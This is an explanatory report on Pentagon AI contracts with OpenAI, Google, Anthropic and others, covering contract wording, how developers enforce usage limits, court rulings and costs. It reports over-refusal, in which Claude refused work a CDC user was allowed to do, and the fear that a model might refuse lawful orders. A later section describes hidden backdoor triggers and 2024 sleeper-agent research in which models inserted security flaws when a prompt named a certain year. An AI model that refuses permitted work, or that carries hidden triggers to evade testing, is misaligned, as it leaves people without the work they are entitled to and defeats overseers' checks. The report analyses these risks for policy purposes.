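In September The Intercept published more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They include an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February, with a section headed "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The section might contain the controls OpenAI describes, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

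The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. This supports the company's statement that its staff will be involved. However, the released passage describes their job as helping government employees use the system, rather than checking what they use it for.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that another of the documents contains a Pentagon request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Such a promise would be hard to combine with full discretion over safety software. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the document was an early draft, that OpenAI rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it.

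It is unclear whether OpenAI signed the version that The Intercept received. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew that confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but they do not establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

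OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines, including no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the published clause prohibits this only where existing rules require human control. Unless the blacked-out pages contain a stricter version, the company is overstating what its contract forbids.

### Google's terms

Google agreed to classified work two months after OpenAI. On 28 April, Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) cited The Information's report that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". Google confirmed the deal the same day, The Next Web reported.

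Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the key sentences of Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Under the agreement, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and the choice of their targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

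Google's weapons wording covers more than OpenAI's because it explicitly mentions target selection and does not depend on what Pentagon policy requires. But it uses "should not", which usually expresses a recommendation, and lawyers normally write "shall not" to create an obligation. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance that an official supervised. If the Pentagon lawfully ignored the recommendation, the sentence about vetoes would leave Google no contractual way to stop it.

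Google also gave up more control over its software. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That describes Google's position, but Turner's objection was that the contract does not enforce it.

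### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later. The approval covers secret data and the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

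Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. He did not name Anthropic, but the reference was clear. His argument for having several suppliers is sound, and it would apply even if all of them had limits like Anthropic's. Warren's letter quotes a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

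The eight companies are not equivalent replacements for Claude. Michael said Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined mainly to provide infrastructure. According to Warren, Reflection had not yet publicly released any AI model.

It is not known whether any company besides OpenAI kept a restriction stricter than the law. The phrase "lawful operational use" does not rule this out, because the Pentagon also applied it to OpenAI, whose contract already contained the March amendment. Other companies could have similar unpublished additions. The documents The Intercept obtained on xAI and Google have no section on oversight, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

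Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. The full text matters because a summary of a contract can easily leave out the most important exception. Warren also asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered anyone wording it did not offer Anthropic.

The Pentagon also widened its choice of models for unclassified work, announcing on 31 August that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

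### Did the clause spread to civilian agencies?

The General Services Administration proposed similar terms for civilian purchasing, then dropped them. On 6 March, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, it published a draft clause for companies that sell AI through its government-wide price list. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have required them to give the government an "irrevocable" licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose", and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

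The draft went further than the Pentagon's demand by also covering the model's behaviour. It barred an AI system from refusing to answer because of its supplier's policies. A developer could therefore have breached the clause by how it trained its model, even if it had no usage policy.

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a large developer's model, which the company uses under standard online terms it cannot negotiate. The company would have had to promise the government that the developer complied with the whole clause, without any practical way to make the developer comply.

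GSA had planned to include the clause in its next price list update. After requests from industry, it left the clause out and extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026).

A revised draft of 17 June dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The government could use a system only for the purposes in each contract, and would receive only the features that the supplier sells commercially. Those features would presumably include a model's ordinary refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that GSA would have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating its contract for cause.

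The June draft was still a proposal, and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says its obligations would take effect only "if finalized". If GSA adopts it, civilian agencies will buy AI on terms much closer to ordinary commercial terms than the Pentagon's are.

### Did employees change any contract?

Soon after the dispute became public, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the two companies' leaders to stand together and "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on domestic mass surveillance and on killing people without human oversight. The letter began with about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google.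 TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand.

More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that in March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity. This appears to be the brief from 38 people working in AI that Judge Lin later cited. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over the controversy.

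OpenAI amended its contract within days, but it is hard to know how much its employees influenced that decision. Far fewer of them had signed the letter than Google employees had. The company also faced a customer backlash that pushed Claude's app above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Public criticism, including the letter, probably helped produce the amendment.

There is no sign that the protests changed Google's contract. In late April, more than 580 employees signed a new letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Google confirmed its Pentagon deal the next day. The Decoder reported over 600 signatories in its article on the deal, and Fortune (2026) reported about a thousand by early May.

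Google's employees had more success in 2018, when their protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, led the company not to renew its contract. Fortune's report suggests that managers learned from that defeat. They shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise.

A Google director resigned over the new contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Bloomberg reported on the day Google confirmed its deal that the company had also quietly dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest. The withdrawal suggests that Google was still avoiding some weapons work, but it did not change what the Pentagon may do with Gemini.

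### The terms compared

Anthropic's earlier terms are included for comparison. "Unpublished" means that neither the company nor the Pentagon has released the wording.

| Company | Permitted uses | Weapons | Surveillance | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Military uses that its policy did not forbid | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Contract terms and Claude's training. No access to Claude on classified systems. |
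| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Models may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with purchased data | OpenAI's own safety software, cloud-only use, cleared staff and a right to terminate. Oversight section blacked out. |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons or target selection without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, perhaps only if it lacks human oversight | No veto over lawful decisions. Google adjusts safety settings at the government's request. Full contract unpublished. |
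| xAI, now part of SpaceX | All lawful uses | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | Lawful operational use | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

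## Can a developer enforce its limits once the military has the model?

A developer can do very little to enforce its limits on a classified network unless the military lets it monitor how people use the model. Anthropic had no such arrangement, so although the Pentagon's contractors had promised to respect Anthropic's two limits, the company could not check whether anyone was breaking them.

This weakness helped Anthropic in court, because a company that cannot see or control a deployed model cannot easily sabotage it.

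### Training, software and contracts

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that detects or blocks them, or make the customer promise not to use the model in certain ways. Anthropic uses all three on its commercial products.

Restrictions trained into Claude work even on a network that Anthropic cannot reach, because they are part of the model. Anthropic has prevented Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit. It also trains Claude on a constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, has said this teaches Claude principles that include "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom".

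Filtering software checks requests as they arrive. A developer can change a filter without training a new model, but the filter is useful only if it can block a request or alert someone who will act. A contract term works only if the customer honors it or someone catches the violation.

Claude Gov had a weaker form of each:

| Kind of limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some requests | Refuses fewer requests |
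| Software | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes block it | Gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything |
| Contract | Anthropic's public usage policy | A looser policy that kept the two limits |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's risk scores. The Pentagon or its contractors presumably can see them. The court also treated it as undisputed that the policy for Pentagon work is "a purely contractual limit".

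Anthropic did not simply train Claude to obey the two limits, which would be difficult because Claude receives only the request, not information about what happens afterwards. Suppose someone gives Claude 40 drone photographs and asks it to rank the vehicles in them by military importance. Anthropic's terms allow this if an officer will review the list, but not if software will send the list straight to armed drones. The request could be identical in both cases. Similarly, a request to match one phone to one address might be part of a search for a spy or one of five million requests in a programme of mass surveillance.

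Anthropic could have trained Claude to refuse every request of this kind, but it would then also have refused much work that the contract allowed.

### From delivery to replacement

When Anthropic finishes a new model for the Pentagon, it delivers the model to the department or a prime contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it answers questions and responds to feedback.

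If the Pentagon approves the model, it deploys the same version the testers saw. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and ordinary use does not change them. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down.

A developer cannot patch a model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which then has to be tested from the start. The Pentagon decides when to switch and can keep using the old model.

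Judge Lin took these facts mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He has an obvious interest in the case, but the government did not contradict his account and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument.

Anthropic knows little about what happens to Claude after delivery. According to Parloff, Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan said at the hearing on 30 July that the company had only second-hand information about how far agencies were winding down their use of Claude. President Trump had ordered them to stop five months earlier.

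### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael's main fear in his memorandum of 2 March was that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so before or during a military operation.

He dropped the claim a week later. His declaration of 24 March discussed only the risks of new versions, and government lawyers later told the court that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

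Michael's fear appears to have been mistaken, since the government has not offered evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. The fear was understandable, because most people use AI models through online accounts that a provider can close in seconds. But the Pentagon could have learned that Claude Gov was different by asking its own engineers or the cloud provider.

Anthropic could still refuse to supply the next model. That would hurt the Pentagon gradually, as its version of Claude fell behind competing models, but it would not leave soldiers without a working tool halfway through a mission.

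### Could a deployed model change by itself?

The "drift" that Michael also warned of cannot happen to a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, because its weights stay the same and Anthropic cannot add data to it.

Users might still notice what looks like drift, because Claude can give different answers to the same question and can perform worse when the world changes. A model that Anthropic trained in 2025 may not recognise a drone that an enemy introduces in 2026 unless someone describes the drone to it. The same is true of every developer's models, and the usual fix is a newer version.

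### Could Anthropic alter the next version?

The government still argues that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Bot Mutiny reports that Michael had cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

Justice Department lawyer James Harlow explained the worry at the July hearing by comparing Claude with a rifle. An inspector can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specifications, he said, but nobody can do this with a frontier model. He argued that each new version gives Anthropic another chance to add an undisclosed restriction. Lin asked whether drones were really so different, since any of them could contain self-destruct software. Harlow answered that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot examine them the way it examines hardware, or even ordinary software.

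Harlow is right that reading a model's weights reveals little about what it will do. Testers have to judge the model by its behaviour, and their chance of finding a problem depends on how well it is hidden. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to refuse all targeting work, testers would probably find out on the first day.

A hidden trigger would be much harder to find. A model might work normally until a prompt mentioned a particular country, and testers who never mentioned that country would see nothing wrong. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

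So the sabotage the Pentagon fears is technically possible, and a model can pass a set of tests without being safe. But the government gave Lin no evidence that its existing tests would miss such a flaw. The Pentagon also audited its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions" and did not claim to have found any. Sabotage would be very risky for Anthropic, since being caught once could destroy the company and send people to prison.

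A less dramatic version of the fear is more plausible. Anthropic might revise Claude's constitution for good reasons and unintentionally produce a model slightly more reluctant to help with lethal operations. The model could pass thousands of tests and then refuse an unusual order in battle. Harlow raised a related concern that a "corporate moral judgment" might end up in a future version.

The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring developers to disclose changes in their training, and by running each new model alongside the old one before relying on it. Both precautions take time, so Hegseth's 30-day target for new models makes thorough testing harder, whichever company supplies the model.

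### When Claude refused government users

The government's best evidence that built-in restrictions matter is the refusals that the D.C. Circuit counted against Anthropic.

One of them was probably the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The California court's order does not describe the prompts that Claude refused, but they could plausibly have been about dangerous germs. Anthropic makes its commercial models cautious on that subject because a member of the public might be trying to build a weapon.

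Anthropic took a while to fix the problem. One of the emails between Michael and Amodei, which begin in December 2025, describes it as "almost resolved".

Harlow told Lin that the incident showed how the danger might appear in wartime. A guardrail had stopped the CDC from doing something it was allowed to do. The point is fair, because a refusal can cause harm even if nobody intended it. A unit under attack may not have time to try another tool or wait for a repair, as a scientist can when a request fails.

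But Claude Gov refuses fewer requests than the commercial model the CDC was using, and the Pentagon tests each version on the kinds of work it plans to use it for. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over usage terms, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the court listed this among the undisputed facts.

The incident is also poor evidence that secret sabotage is a risk. A user who gets a refusal knows immediately that something is wrong and can complain, as the CDC's experience shows. The court's account also does not connect the refusals to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic would not allow.

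### Would OpenAI's safeguards work better?

If OpenAI's safety software and security-cleared staff can enforce its terms, as the company says, it has a real advantage over Anthropic.

The size of OpenAI's advantage depends on details that it and the Pentagon have not made public. A filter on a classified network could stop a prohibited request only if the Pentagon let it block requests. If the filter only recorded requests, someone at OpenAI would need permission to read the records. If the filter couldn't block requests and nobody at OpenAI could read the records, it would be little better than Claude Gov's risk scores.

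If the filter can block requests, the Pentagon has accepted something from OpenAI that it said it feared from Anthropic. A filter that wrongly stopped a request during an operation would do the harm that Michael described, and OpenAI might be able to change the filter's rules without training a new model. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI with this power, or the two sides may have agreed that the filter will not block anything the Pentagon considers lawful. In the second case, the filter could not enforce any limit stricter than the Pentagon's reading of the law.

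Cleared staff could notice things that software misses, such as an office that keeps asking for help with a programme it will not describe. But the government grants their clearances and decides which programmes they may see. An engineer who found a prohibited use could not lawfully describe it to an OpenAI executive who was not authorised to know. The engineer could raise it with officials inside the programme or report it to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, but OpenAI might never hear of it.

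### How would anyone discover a breach?

If a Pentagon office used Claude to compile files on millions of Americans, in breach of Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would learn of it only if someone who knew told the company or the story reached the press. The analysts would know, as would the lawyers who approved the programme and perhaps some of the contractor's engineers. Anyone who read Claude Gov's risk scores might also notice a pattern, if the software checked for that kind of use.

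Most of those who know how the military uses the model would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Disclosing classified information without permission is a crime, and a contractor depends on the Pentagon for its business. Anthropic has a Top Secret clearance, but its staff can learn about a secret programme only if officials also decide that they need to know.

Anthropic could ask how the military was using its model, but when one of its executives asked about the operation abroad, the government treated the question as a reason to distrust the company. Harlow told Lin that the question alone had concerned the contractor, and that it was not an executive's place to question how or why the military was using the company's technology.

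If that view prevails, a supplier has almost no safe way to check whether the Pentagon is keeping a promise. The Pentagon has good reason to keep operational details from its suppliers, and a casual conversation with a contractor is a poor way to investigate a possible breach. But Anthropic had no formal procedure for asking, or at least none appears in the court's account. A contract could provide one by naming an official with a security clearance to receive such questions.

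### What could the developer do about a breach?

Even with good evidence, Anthropic would struggle to get a useful remedy. Where Claude reached the Pentagon through a prime contractor, Anthropic's agreement was with that contractor. A subcontractor generally cannot sue the government over a contract it did not sign, so Anthropic would have to bring its claim against the contractor, its own business partner.

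A direct contract would remove that obstacle, but secrecy could still prevent Anthropic from enforcing its limits. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two defence companies and the Navy blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The companies' defence depended on state secrets, so the Supreme Court declined to decide who was right and gave neither side a remedy. If a court did the same in a dispute over Claude, Anthropic would have no remedy either.

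Damages would not help a developer much in enforcing its limits. When the government breaches a contract, courts usually award damages instead of ordering it to stop, and damages are meant to cover the supplier's losses. Anthropic might have lost no money if the Pentagon had used Claude for surveillance, since the people harmed would have been those being watched.

Anthropic could end the agreement, but the deployed model would keep working. The contract might require the Pentagon to delete it, but Anthropic would again have to take the Pentagon's word that it had.

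Refusing to supply the next version is the only remedy entirely within the developer's control. It would work slowly and would now carry a serious risk, because the government has already excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems for refusing its terms.

An independent audit would make a contractual limit easier to enforce. Claude Gov already scores each prompt for risk, so an auditor with a security clearance could examine the highest-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic only whether someone had broken a limit. The company would learn no operational secrets and gain no power to interrupt a mission. For this to work, the risk scoring would have to cover the prohibited uses, and the Pentagon would have to let the auditor see the records even when they were embarrassing.

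## What has happened to Anthropic and its limits since the break?

Anthropic has kept both limits, and its revenue has grown several times over even though it lost its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon has moved most of its AI work to other models, although at least one of its agencies reportedly began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, within weeks of the break. Congress does not appear to have written either limit into law as of early December 2026.

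### Do the two limits still stand?

Anthropic wrote in its reply to Hegseth's post of 27 February that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" from the Pentagon would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It does not appear to have softened that position since.

The limits are harder to find in the company's published rules. Anthropic's current public usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, contains neither "lethal autonomous warfare" nor "mass surveillance of Americans". Those phrases come from Anthropic's separate, unpublished terms for military customers. The Pentagon has since cancelled its direct agreement with the company.

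Anthropic's public policy still lets the company write such separate terms for "certain governmental customers". The wording matches the version that ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, recorded in March in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). ConductAtlas points out that, under this clause, Anthropic alone decides whether a government customer's safeguards are adequate.

The clause also sets no minimum, so Anthropic could drop both limits for a government customer without changing its public policy, and outsiders might never learn of it. Doing so would not break any published rule, though it would badly embarrass the company, which has defended the limits in two courts.

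### What does the new public policy forbid?

Anthropic presented most of the November changes as clarifications. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), they are based partly on misuse in weapons development and surveillance that the company had seen over the past year.

*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ban on weapons work now explicitly covers arming drones, as well as software and components such as those for targeting and fire control. The ban makes no exception for human oversight, so an ordinary customer may not use Claude to build targeting software even if an officer approves every shot.

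The surveillance rule is also broader than Anthropic's limit for the military. It forbids tracking people without their consent through their location, online activity, communications or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". Searching old records from a data broker can therefore count as tracking. The rule does not mention nationality or require the surveillance to be "mass", so it also protects a single person in another country.

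| Use of Claude | Public policy | Pentagon terms before the break |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting office memos | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suggesting targets for an officer to approve | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Running a weapon that attacks with nobody able to intervene | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tracking one foreign spy abroad | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Profiling five million Americans from purchased records | Forbidden | Forbidden |

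The public rule would be too strict for the Pentagon, but it shows that Anthropic can restrict surveillance without using the vague word "mass".

The new policy also has rules for machines that act on Claude's instructions without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Something other than the model must enforce limits on things like speed and operating area.

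These rules cover civilian machines, such as delivery drones, because the policy bans weapons. They are still much more precise than the "proper guardrails" Amodei wanted for autonomous weapons. A weapon that kept attacking after an enemy jammed its radio link would violate a similar rule. The rule would need adapting for weapons, since it is unclear what a safe state would be for a missile in flight.

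Anthropic has also made it easier to act against a customer. Its old policy let it suspend or restrict access if it learned of a violation, but the new one requires only a suspicion, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can now also issue a warning. The change would have little effect on a classified network, where the company cannot see what users are doing. If Anthropic asked for the same power in a future Pentagon deal, the deal could be harder to reach, because Michael originally feared that the company would cut off service when it thought someone had broken its rules.

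### What did refusing cost?

The largest figures for Anthropic's lost revenue are its own forecasts. It told the California court that it could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

Those forecasts assumed that all the government's measures would stay in force and that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March prevented that, and in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recognised that the injunction had limited the immediate damage. Anthropic also had an incentive to predict large losses, since evidence of serious harm helps a plaintiff get an injunction.

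Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court's decision of 25 September left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon work. Heavy losses among defence clients therefore remain plausible. A company-wide loss of several billion dollars is less likely, because that forecast depended on the wider measures.

The documented losses are smaller. The cancelled Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. That is less than 1% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly on course to earn as of February.

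One partner, which had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). President Trump's order covered the FDA, a civilian health agency, but neither supply chain designation did. Before the injunction, defence contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many were looking for ways to end it. The court did not give a total for the business Anthropic lost.

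More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. The court did not say how many of them left. Anthropic tried to reassure them that the designation applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts.

Companies that had taken no part in the argument over the two limits also bore costs. Trade associations supporting Anthropic told the court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. A company whose product contained work done with Claude did not know whether it had to remove that work.

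Investors initially feared something much worse. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out on 2 March that Anthropic cannot survive without the chips it buys from Nvidia, which also does business with the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced Nvidia to choose between Anthropic and the military.

Some of the military's largest suppliers kept working with Anthropic. By the time the company filed confidentially for a share offering, it had secured large amounts of computing capacity from Amazon and Google, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. It had also arranged to rent a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's businesses, which include the Pentagon supplier SpaceX.

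### What did Anthropic gain?

Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the break, LightSource reported. The publicity clearly helped, but a free download brings in money only if the user later pays.

Anthropic's revenue also grew extremely quickly. The usual measure is annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is the revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year.

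| Time | Reported annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| February 2026 | About $14 billion |
| Confidential share-offering filing | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | More than $65 billion |

The first and last figures come from Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, and the other two come from Particle News. Weiss Ratings warns that a run rate is not audited full-year revenue. It also says Anthropic may count the full price of some sales made through cloud companies, including the part those companies keep, which would make it look larger compared with rivals that count only their own share.

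Even with those cautions, a fourfold increase after February suggests that Anthropic is not in serious trouble. Before the confidential filing, investors put $65 billion into the company in one funding round, at a valuation of about $965 billion, while the Pentagon still classed it as a supply chain risk.

Refusing the Pentagon probably explains little of this growth. Annualised revenue had already risen by more than half between the end of 2025 and February. Claude Code, a tool that helps developers write and review software, was one of the company's fastest-growing products, and LightSource reported that it was generating billions of dollars in annualised revenue. Some customers may have chosen Claude because they admired Anthropic's position, but revenue totals cannot show how many.

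The growth also does not prove that the feared losses were imaginary, because a company can quadruple its revenue and still miss out on billions it would otherwise have earned.

### Did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

The Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI "workflows" off Anthropic's models by mid-June, according to a post on X that Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider and would give the military a range of AI tools.

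That is rapid progress for three and a half months, but the figure is hard to interpret because the Pentagon did not define "workflow" in the passage Fortune quoted. Moving a tool that summarises emails is much easier than replacing a model inside classified planning software, yet each might count as one workflow. The remaining third could have included the hardest and most important work. The Pentagon had ordered staff to remove the rest by early September, but it does not appear to have announced that they have finished.

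Claude was still on Pentagon systems during the war with Iran. On 8 April, when the D.C. Circuit cited "an active military conflict" in refusing to suspend the designation, the Pentagon had only begun removing the model. The timing alone does not show whether anyone used Claude to plan strikes, but commanders did keep it in wartime even though their own department had called its maker an unacceptable security threat. They had little choice, because removing it overnight could have disrupted operations. Hegseth had allowed up to six months for that reason.

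### Mythos

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity. Such a model can help engineers find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company, and later gave government partners access. It told the California court that it had committed substantial resources to this security work at no cost to national security customers.

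On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials. Anthropic called the discussions about working together on Mythos "productive and constructive". News reports in the court record said that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, was preparing rules that would let agencies use the model.

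The same reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The NSA's reported decision is more surprising, because the agency is part of the Pentagon, where the Section 4713 designation was still in force. The phase-out period might have permitted the NSA to use Anthropic's technology, but adopting a new model is an unusual step while phasing out a supplier.

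Defensive work on software did not require either side to give way on the two limits, since finding a flaw in a power company's software is neither mass surveillance nor autonomous warfare. The NSA's interest in hacking was not necessarily an obstacle either, because Anthropic's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations by January. The terms on which the NSA received Mythos are not public. They matter because Anthropic had spent the winter trying to keep Pentagon agencies such as the NSA from using Claude to analyse commercial data about Americans.

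Many civilian agencies had also dropped Claude after Trump's order. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it from view, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the first week. Even after Lin's injunction, an agency that had already switched to another model might reasonably decide not to pay to switch back while the case continued.

### Was the June export-control action connected?

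The government took separate action against Anthropic under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used these controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company was able to restore them on 1 July.

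Fortune reported the export restriction alongside the Pentagon's announcement about moving its workflows. Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the restriction, and the Pentagon published its figures on the Monday. The timing does not show that one dispute caused the other, though it might make readers suspect a single campaign against the company.

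Some evidence also points to a wider policy of restricting powerful models. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, although it had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and had no comparable quarrel with officials. However, the government only requested OpenAI's restriction, whereas it made Anthropic's compulsory. Bad feeling from the earlier dispute might have affected how officials treated Anthropic, even if it was not their reason for acting.

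### Has Congress written either limit into law?

Congress does not appear to have put either limit into law. Senator Warren pointed out in July that no law prohibited the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the government's purchases of Americans' data remain largely unregulated.

Lawmakers have considered both subjects. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but this is an early step. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto. Negotiators from the two chambers often drop or weaken committee provisions when they agree on a final defence bill.

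The wording of a law would also matter. If Congress required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in every weapon, the phrase in the Pentagon's directive, the requirement would be harder to abolish than the directive, but officials could still approve a weapon that attacks without a human deciding on each target. To match Anthropic's limit, a law would have to forbid weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

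The House came closer on surveillance in 2024, when it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. Anthropic's limit applies at a later stage, to what Claude may do with data an agency already has. A law like this could have stopped the agency from buying the data for the five million profiles, whichever model it planned to use.

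### How would a statute differ from Anthropic's terms?

If Anthropic refuses to build the profiles, the Pentagon can ask another company or write its own software. A ban passed by Congress would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon's own software. It would cover even models supplied under an all-lawful-uses clause, because the use would no longer be lawful. But it would apply only to the agencies that Congress named. A provision in a defence bill might restrict the Pentagon and leave the Department of Homeland Security free to do the same thing.

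Congress can also enforce limits in ways that a supplier cannot. Its intelligence and armed services committees can question officials in secret, demand reports on classified programmes and refuse to fund them. An official who ignores a statutory ban breaks the law as well as a contract.

People under surveillance might still struggle to enforce the law themselves. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who brought it could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Someone profiled in a classified database would have the same problem. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring regular audits or by making agencies notify people once secrecy was no longer necessary.

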